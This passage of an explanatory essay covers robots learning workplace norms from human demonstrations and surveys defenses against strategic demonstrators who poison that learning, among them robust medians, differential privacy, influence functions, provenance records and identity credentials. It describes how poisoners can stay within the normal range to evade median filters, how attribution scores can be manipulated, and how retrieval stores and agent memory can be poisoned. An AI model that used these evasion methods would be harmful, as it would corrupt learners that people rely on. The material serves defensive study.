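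In simulations of a simple vehicle avoiding three differently shaped obstacles, the method correctly classified 99.96, 100 and 99.56 percent of 2,500 test points when the starts and goals were chosen, and 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 percent when they were random. For a simulated drone, the figures were 99.19 percent with chosen situations and 94.23 percent with random ones.

These results show that well-chosen situations are more informative, but not that they resist deception. Qiu and colleagues assume that every demonstrator takes a path that no small change would improve, and a computer calculated those paths in the simulations. We can therefore only infer how much the method would help against people who act strategically.

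Letting the robot choose the tasks should help against people who choose when to mislead it. If the robot asks a porter to carry a tray across the hospital at three in the afternoon, she can't restrict her misleading behavior to quiet nights. The robot could also choose tasks with a very tempting shortcut, so that people would give up more by taking a detour to mislead it.

The method could also give a liar more influence, because the robot asks about the places where it has the least evidence to contradict her. Suppose the strict robot assumes that 10 percent of people mislead it. Seeing one person avoid a shortcut that 80 percent would take if it were allowed still raises its confidence in a ban from 50 to 78 percent. The request also tells the liar that the robot is watching and what it is trying to learn. Giving the same task to several people chosen at random would reduce both problems.

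Some situations may be harder to exploit than others, whatever the learner does. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who alter the rewards that a reinforcement learning system receives. An attacker can sometimes leave the rewards for the target behavior alone and make every alternative look worse. Once the system behaves as the attacker wants, little more needs to be altered. In some environments, the options have so much in common that this strategy is impossible, and the attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as training lasts, even if the learner has no special defenses.

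Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derived a test that distinguishes the two kinds of environment. The test applies to altered rewards, not to demonstrated norms, but it suggests that designers should consider the environment a robot learns in as well as its learning method.

A robot that chooses situations by uncertainty can easily miss a change in the norms. Once it has plenty of data about the ward, the model's uncertainty stays low even if the hospital has since lifted the ban, so the robot won't ask again. Designers would need to make it repeat old questions from time to time. They would also need to consider who can carry out the tasks. A wheelchair user who takes a longer route to avoid a step could lead the robot to infer a ban that doesn't exist, but if the designers exclude her, the robot will learn nothing from her about norms that affect her.

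### Discounting unusual behavior

Other methods reduce the effect of data that differ from the rest, without modeling anyone's motives. For example, the strategyproof method for human feedback takes a median instead of an average. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to robots that copy demonstrated actions.

Standard imitation learning picks the behavior with the smallest average error over all demonstrations, so a few extreme ones can distort the result. One more robust method shuffles the recorded actions into small batches, averages the errors within each batch, and learns from the batch with the median average. If 10 percent of the records are bad and each batch holds three, at most 30 percent of the batches contain a bad record. Since most batches are clean, the median must fall within the range of their averages.

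On a simulated hopping robot, this method performed close to the expert's level with up to 20 percent of the data corrupted, while standard imitation did far worse. Its guarantee holds only if less than half the data is corrupted.

That condition is harder to meet for exceptions. In the earlier example, the robot saw 100 avoidances of the ward, ten of them at night, and then seven strategic crossings at night. If it pools all its records, the crossings make up 6.5 percent and it will probably dismiss them as noise, but it would dismiss evidence of a real rule about visiting hours in the same way. If it treats the night separately, the crossings make up 41 percent, which is close to a majority.

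Misleading behavior can also look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) points out that medians and similar rules assume that malicious contributions are statistical outliers, so an attacker can get past them by staying within the normal range. For example, a porter who takes the corridor is doing what many honest people do.

An honest minority, however, may be a real outlier, and a method that resists liars can exclude it. A proof in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose seven of ten people report 0 and three report 1. A rule guaranteed to withstand any three liars has to return 0, because the seven who agree might be the only honest ones. If all ten are honest, the true average is 0.3, and the rule has excluded three people completely. If those three are the first to adopt a new norm, the result won't reflect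 that change either.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this effect with real medical data. The study used *federated learning*, in which several hospitals train one model by sharing proposed updates but not their patient records. It tested eight ways of combining the updates, in more than 54,000 training runs with four to six hospitals or regions. When every hospital had an equal say, the median and similar rules gave the least weight to the most unusual honest hospital. In the heart disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, which had only 6 percent of the patients. In the other two datasets, it tended to be one of the larger contributors.

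Weighting hospitals by how much data they hold created a different problem when one hospital held most of the data. In a set of skin images, one center held 53.4 percent of the training data, so it alone determined the weighted median. When that center was the attacker, rules that depended on the weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. Similarly, a robot that took a median over passages would follow any porter who made more than half of them. Taking the median over people would avoid this.

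Better screening can spare some honest outliers. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied federated systems that give more weight to participants for whom the model works badly. These participants legitimately send unusually large updates, so a filter based only on size can't tell their updates from ones an attacker has inflated. Their method also checks whether an update could have come from a plausible mixture of data, and it rejected less than 10 percent of these participants' honest submissions. However, it needs a small set of examples that the designers already trust, which for norm learning would mean knowing some of the norms in advance.

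Ordinary majority rule has a similar effect on minorities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot whose raters prefer direct answers by 60 percent to 40. A model trained on their combined ratings learns to be direct, which suits the 40 percent poorly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examined how people label hateful and offensive posts, found that three raters per post are too few to tell a real difference in values from a mistake. A robot that sees one person in three behave differently has the same problem, and that person may also be trying to mislead it.

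### Limiting the influence of each record

*Differential privacy* was designed to stop a trained model from revealing anyone's data, but it also limits how much anyone's data can change the model. A training procedure is differentially private if changing one record barely affects the probability of any result:

P(result) ≤ e^ε × P(result if one record were different) + δ

A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual method limits how much each record can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise. This method is closely related to the cap on evidence from one person. Vallinayagam and colleagues note that private methods and methods that resist bad data are roughly equivalent for choosing between two hypotheses.

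In *Crowding Out the Noise* (2026, first released in 2025), Solanki, Bhange and colleagues tested how this affects groups that try to change a model together. As in the résumé experiments of Hardt and colleagues, the members added a signal to their data and changed the labels. Across résumés, two sets of images and bank marketing records, a group needed more members to succeed when privacy was stricter. The noise also made the models less accurate, and Solanki and colleagues concluded that a company couldn't shut out a large group this way without making its own model uncompetitive.

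The protection weakens quickly when one person supplies many records. If one record has a limit of ε, a group of k records has a limit of kε. With ε at 1 and ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten records can change it by a factor of about 22,000. A porter who takes forty walks is therefore almost unrestricted unless the designers treat everything she does as one record.

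Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar choice between protecting single steps and whole sequences of behavior. They use differential privacy to train systems on recorded behavior and prove a limit on the damage an attacker could do. They can guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50 percent when up to 7 percent of the data is poisoned, whereas an earlier method could guarantee this only up to 0.008 percent. But performance here means reward, and a robot could keep most of its reward while breaking a norm it had failed to learn. They also offer a stricter guarantee that the robot's action in a particular situation won't change, which would be more useful for prohibitions.

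The noise hides rare behavior most, whether or not that behavior is honest. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier findings that this kind of training can reduce accuracy more for minority groups. A norm that only a few people follow, or that applies only at night, leaves few records, so it would probably be among the first norms the model loses.

Some groups that change their data together are trying to correct a harmful system, and differential privacy weakens them as much as it weakens saboteurs. Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could adopt it to weaken such groups and present it as a benefit to users, though they found no specific evidence of this. Differential privacy would also suppress what the robot learns from a few staff members who start using a newly reopened ward, until more people join them.

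## Detecting strategic behavior and tracing the source of demonstrations

The defenses described so far limit the influence of misleading behavior, but most of them also limit the influence of honest people. A designer who could identify strategic demonstrators could exclude only their records. But motives don't appear in the data, and every sign of strategic behavior can also have an innocent cause.

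### Signs of strategy and their innocent explanations

One sign of strategic behavior is that people act differently when the learner is around. A driver who slows down only near a car covered in sensors may want to influence what the car learns, or may just fear being reported.

Detecting strategic behavior requires recording people when they think nobody is watching and comparing that with how they act when they know they are observed. Even then, the comparison can miss a real change. Participants in a study by Treiman and colleagues kept up their new behavior after the training ended, so comparing their behavior during and after training would have revealed little.

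Another sign is an unexplained sacrifice, such as a detour that gains the porter nothing. This mainly helps detect tightening, because someone who loosens a ban usually gets the shortcut she wanted. A sore knee, a friend on the corridor, or a wish to teach would also explain the detour.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) told some players of the ultimatum game that only other people would face the AI they were training. These players rejected unfair offers more often than players who weren't training an AI, and about as often as those who expected to face it themselves. An auditor looking for unexplained sacrifices would have flagged them, although they may only have wanted the AI to treat others fairly.

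These experiments show that a data-collection notice can change behavior without any hidden plan, even though a sudden change after a notice looks more suspicious. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people trained an AI that would later respond to proposals. A calculating participant would have accepted unfair offers, both to take the money and to teach the AI to accept them, but participants tended to reject them, which suggests intuition rather than strategy. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the earlier participants "could just be taking the easy way out." The researchers had not asked about their motives.

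A notice can also remind staff of a rule they had been neglecting. In that case, their behavior after the notice is better evidence of the norm than their behavior before it.

When several people deviate in the same way, they may have planned it. If five porters start avoiding a hospital ward in the same week, they may have agreed to do so, or they may all be responding to a wet floor, a new rota or a training course they attended.

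If strategic behavior were rare, most of the people even a good test flags would be innocent. If 1 percent of a hospital's 400 staff were strategic, a test that flags 80 percent of strategic people and 5 percent of everybody else would flag about three strategic people and 20 others. If 10 percent were strategic, it would flag 32 strategic people and 18 others.

### Ranking people instead of judging them

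Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, studied a similar problem in US health insurance. The government pays insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers gain by reporting diagnoses that patients don't have. In their model, an insurer chooses the reported rate of a diagnosis, d, to maximize

payout(d) − λ × cost(d − d*)

Here d* is the true rate and λ measures how strongly the insurer is deterred from exaggerating. Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can determine λ from the reports alone, because a high reported rate could come from an honest insurer with sick patients or a dishonest one with healthy patients. In their example, one insurer reports 10 percent when the true rate is 5, and another reports about 14 percent when the true rate is 12. An auditor who saw only the reports would suspect the second insurer, although the first exaggerates more.

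An auditor can, however, rank insurers by predicting what each would report about the same group of patients, based on how it treated similar patients in past reports, and sorting the insurers by the difference. In simulations with 20 agents whose populations differed widely, auditing the top seven caught 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52 percent for a standard method that looks for unusual data. When the agents had similar populations, the two methods did about equally well.

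For the ward, this means comparing porters who make the same deliveries at the same hours. The method assumes that any remaining difference is due to gaming, so a porter with a bad knee could top the ranking. Chang and colleagues call this a strong assumption that data cannot verify, and warn that people could use such rankings against those least able to answer an accusation. They suggest a trial period in which auditors can see the rankings but do not act on them.

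### Finding the records that a rule depends on

A designer can also investigate the learned rule instead of the people. The simplest way is to leave out one record, retrain the learner and see what changes. If the strict robot has seen 100 avoidances and one crossing, leaving out the crossing makes it infer the ban again, so its conclusion that there is no ban depends on that one record.

Retraining a large model for every record would take far too long. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model. It calculates how the model's parameters would shift if one record counted slightly more, and how that shift would affect some behavior of interest. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to the preference data used to train language models. They first train a reward model, which predicts the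 answers people prefer, and collect a small set of comparisons that they trust. They then score each training record:

influence = −(gradient on trusted set) × H⁻¹ × (gradient on record)

A gradient gives the direction of parameter change that would raise the error fastest. H describes how the training error curves around the trained model, and its inverse converts the record's gradient into an estimated shift in the parameters. A positive score means the record makes the model worse on the trusted set, so reviewers start with the highest-scoring records.

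To test the method, Min and colleagues altered some labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favor long or flattering answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.80 at finding the labels that favored length and 0.71 at finding those that favored flattery. Other methods that rated each record scored about 0.6.

In the original, unaltered data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the rest ties, so deleting everything the method flagged would have removed many sound judgments.

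Sincere people can also produce harmful records. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, a non-expert labeler had no wish to mislead the model, but his labels pulled it away from an expert's standard because he weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently than she did. Influence scores based on the expert's labels showed how to adjust his weights, and his agreement with her rose by 15.8 percent.

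In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) adapted influence functions to robots that copy demonstrations. After training, the robot attempts the task several times. The method estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions in each attempt, then adds up these contributions, multiplying each by +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Demonstrations that mostly contributed to failures rank lowest.

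In one test, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion when another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion appeared more often with a particular background color, so the robot learned to rely partly on the color and succeeded only 44 percent of the time. After Agia and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked half of the demonstrations, it succeeded 84 percent of the time. A robot that inferred a false exception to a norm from the time of day would make a similar mistake, and the same method might find the demonstrations behind it. But someone would first have to recognize that the robot had broken the norm and count the attempt as a failure.

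*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the processor time for these calculations from about 8,055 hours to 26 for a robot model with billions of parameters. On six tasks with real robots, the model succeeded 68 percent of the time after training on the two-thirds of demonstrations that ATHENA ranked highest, compared with 60 percent after training on all of them. It succeeded 47 percent of the time after training on the same number of demonstrations chosen by a measure of expert-defined quality. The apparent skill of a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to what a robot will learn from it.

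All these tools can miss strategic demonstrators who work together. If two people cross the ward in front of the strict robot, leaving out either crossing changes nothing, because the other still rules out the ban. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores such interactions. *UTrace* (2024) traces bad data to the users who supplied it. It instead measures how closely each record's gradient matches that of the unwanted behavior. For a given model, a record's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist, so users cannot hide bad data by spreading it among themselves.

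For very large language models, the estimates are less certain. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions on language-model pretraining data, cites earlier signs that these functions respond mostly to surface features of text and struggle to find the source of facts. People can also manipulate the estimates. Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, considered a system that pays people according to how much their data contributes, and inflated one participant's payment by 185 to 643 percent. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, manipulated a related measure with access only to the model's outputs.

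These attacks aim for a bigger payment, whereas a strategic demonstrator would usually want her records to seem unimportant. They still show that influence scores are not reliable evidence against someone with a reason to distort them. An accuser could distort the evidence too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim and ignore the others.

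### Checking against a small trusted set

Min and colleagues' method needs some data that nobody has distorted. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough to detect biased labels accurately, but the comparisons had to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from another source, the score for finding labels that favored length fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

An older method uses trusted data more directly. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make the learner's predictions match every trusted item. In practice, its algorithm lets labels change by degrees and penalizes each change. The penalty starts so high that hardly any labels change, and the algorithm keeps halving it until it has flagged as many records as an expert is willing to check.

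A few trusted items can expose errors some distance away. In one test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 points that followed a wave and flipped 24 of them vertically. Using three trusted points near one side of the damaged region, their method flagged errors throughout the region, while an influence function found only errors close to the trusted points and missed half of the total. In another test, 133 of 400 digit images had wrong labels, and the method suggested the right correction for more than half of the 133 in fewer than 200 attempts.

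But the smallest correction may not include everything that went wrong. In the earlier example, seven night crossings led the tolerant robot to infer that the ward was open at night. If the hospital confirms that the ban applies at all hours, leaving out any one of the seven makes the all-hours ban about 3.5 times as probable as a daytime-only ban. The smallest correction is then one crossing, even if all seven were part of the same plan. The calculation doesn't determine which one to choose, so the reviewer has to look at all seven.

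A learner can also contradict a trusted item when all its data are sincere. Zhang and colleagues give three cases, each of which could arise in the ward. The learner may be too simple, like a robot that can't represent the time of day. It may have little data near the trusted item, perhaps because it has rarely observed the ward at night. Or it may mistake random variation for a pattern and infer an exception from a few ordinary violations. When Zhang and colleagues ran their method in cases like these, every record it flagged was sincere.

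If everyone knows which rules the hospital will check, a strategic demonstrator can behave sincerely on those rules and mislead the robot about the rest. The designers would do better to keep some trusted items private and replace them from time to time.

### Tracing a mistake to its source

Some methods start from a mistake that appears after deployment. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one for systems that look up stored texts before they answer. When a user reports a wrong answer, the method retrieves the texts most relevant to the question, identifies any that caused the error, and repeats the search until none of the top results is suspect. A similar search might find the entry in an agent's memory that led it to treat one shortcut as a general rule.

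*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method for identifying which participants caused a particular error in a model. During training, a central server saves intermediate versions of the model and the updates each participant sent, then uses these records to trace the error. The method requires someone to notice the error first, and it works only if the server kept the right records.

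### What a record of a demonstration should hold

*Provenance* is a record of who produced a piece of data, when, and under what conditions. For norm learning, it would have to cover the demonstrator's situation as well as her movements.

| The record holds | It helps a designer check | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, by name or code | Whether forty walks came from one person or forty | Whether several people had a plan |
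| When and where | Whether an exception rests on a few quiet nights | What happened while the recording was off |
| Which task, and who chose it | Whether a detour was part of the job | Private reasons for the detour |
| Whether the person knew of the learner, and what the notice said | How behavior changed after the notice | What the person guessed or believed |
| Who paid, and for what | Whether a sponsor wanted a particular lesson | Gains that nobody declared |

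The wording of the notice matters because people may respond to what they think the learner will do. Treiman and colleagues told participants that their choices would train an AI but did not say how. The researchers expect that people who knew the AI's goal would adapt to it, for example by becoming more punitive toward an AI that maximizes its own earnings.

A digital signature makes such a record hard to alter unnoticed. The recording device computes a short fingerprint of the data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the data have not changed. If each record also includes the fingerprint of the one before, removing a record from the middle can be detected. A pause in recording, like those Meta allowed its employees, would show up as a gap in time, although nobody could tell from the record what happened during it.

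Existing standards cover parts of this. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard, published in 2013, provides a general vocabulary for recording which person or program produced a piece of data, when, and through what activity. C2PA, a standard backed by Adobe and Microsoft among others, attaches a signed history to images, video and other files. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, has a standard for describing the origin and intended use of whole datasets. None of the three has a field for recording whether a demonstrator knew that a machine was learning from her. In robotics, the RoboMimic demonstrations that Agia and colleagues used are labeled for quality but not for motive.

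Provenance can show that behavior really occurred, but not that it was sincere. Someone adding invented crossings to the robot's records would need a valid signature for each. Porters who really crossed the ward to mislead the robot would have valid signatures, and every field in their records could be true.

### Counting people instead of accounts

The cap on evidence per person fails if a porter with three badges can pass for three people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

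Verifying identities prevents this. An issuer, such as the hospital's personnel office, checks who each person is and gives her a single credential. The recording device attaches that credential to everything she does. The learner then groups the records by credential before it applies the cap, so her forty walks count as evidence from one person.

The robot doesn't need her name for this. The issuer can give it a code that stands for the same porter every time, and give other systems different codes so that their owners can't combine the records. The robot can then count people without identifying them, although whoever holds the list linking codes to names can still identify them.

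People can also lend or sell their credentials, and three real porters who agree on a plan will pass every check. For software agents, the credential should belong to the operator, since one operator could run a thousand agents with the same aim.

### Privacy and the effects of being watched

A signed record of who walked where, and when, is also a log of employees' movements. Managers could use it to discipline staff for taking breaks or meeting a union organizer, and a leak would expose everyone in it, as happened with the recordings at Meta. Designers can reduce these risks by deleting raw recordings early. According to *UTrace*, a system that saves gradients during training can trace bad data later without keeping the data. But gradients can reveal a lot about the data that produced them, so they need protection too.

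More observation may also make more people strategic. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that people may change their behavior when they can anticipate how an algorithm will use their data, which becomes more likely as algorithms become more transparent. A hospital that makes porters sign in for every walk reminds them each time that a robot is learning from them. If the hospital also publishes the signs of strategic behavior it looks for, anyone who wants to mislead the robot will know what to avoid.

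Being watched can distort the evidence even if nobody is strategic. Suppose the ward is open to everyone and 80 percent of people normally cut through. Once their names are recorded, 60 percent of those people take the corridor to be safe. Crossings fall to 32 percent of passages, below the 36 percent at which the evidence balances for the tolerant robot, so the robot will eventually infer a ban that nobody meant to teach.

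Recording people in secret would avoid this effect, but it would take away their chance to object and work only until somebody found out. A less intrusive approach is to introduce the recording one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards using door counters that log totals but not identities. The hospital could then estimate how much the recording changes behavior on average and correct for it without deciding which porters were strategic.
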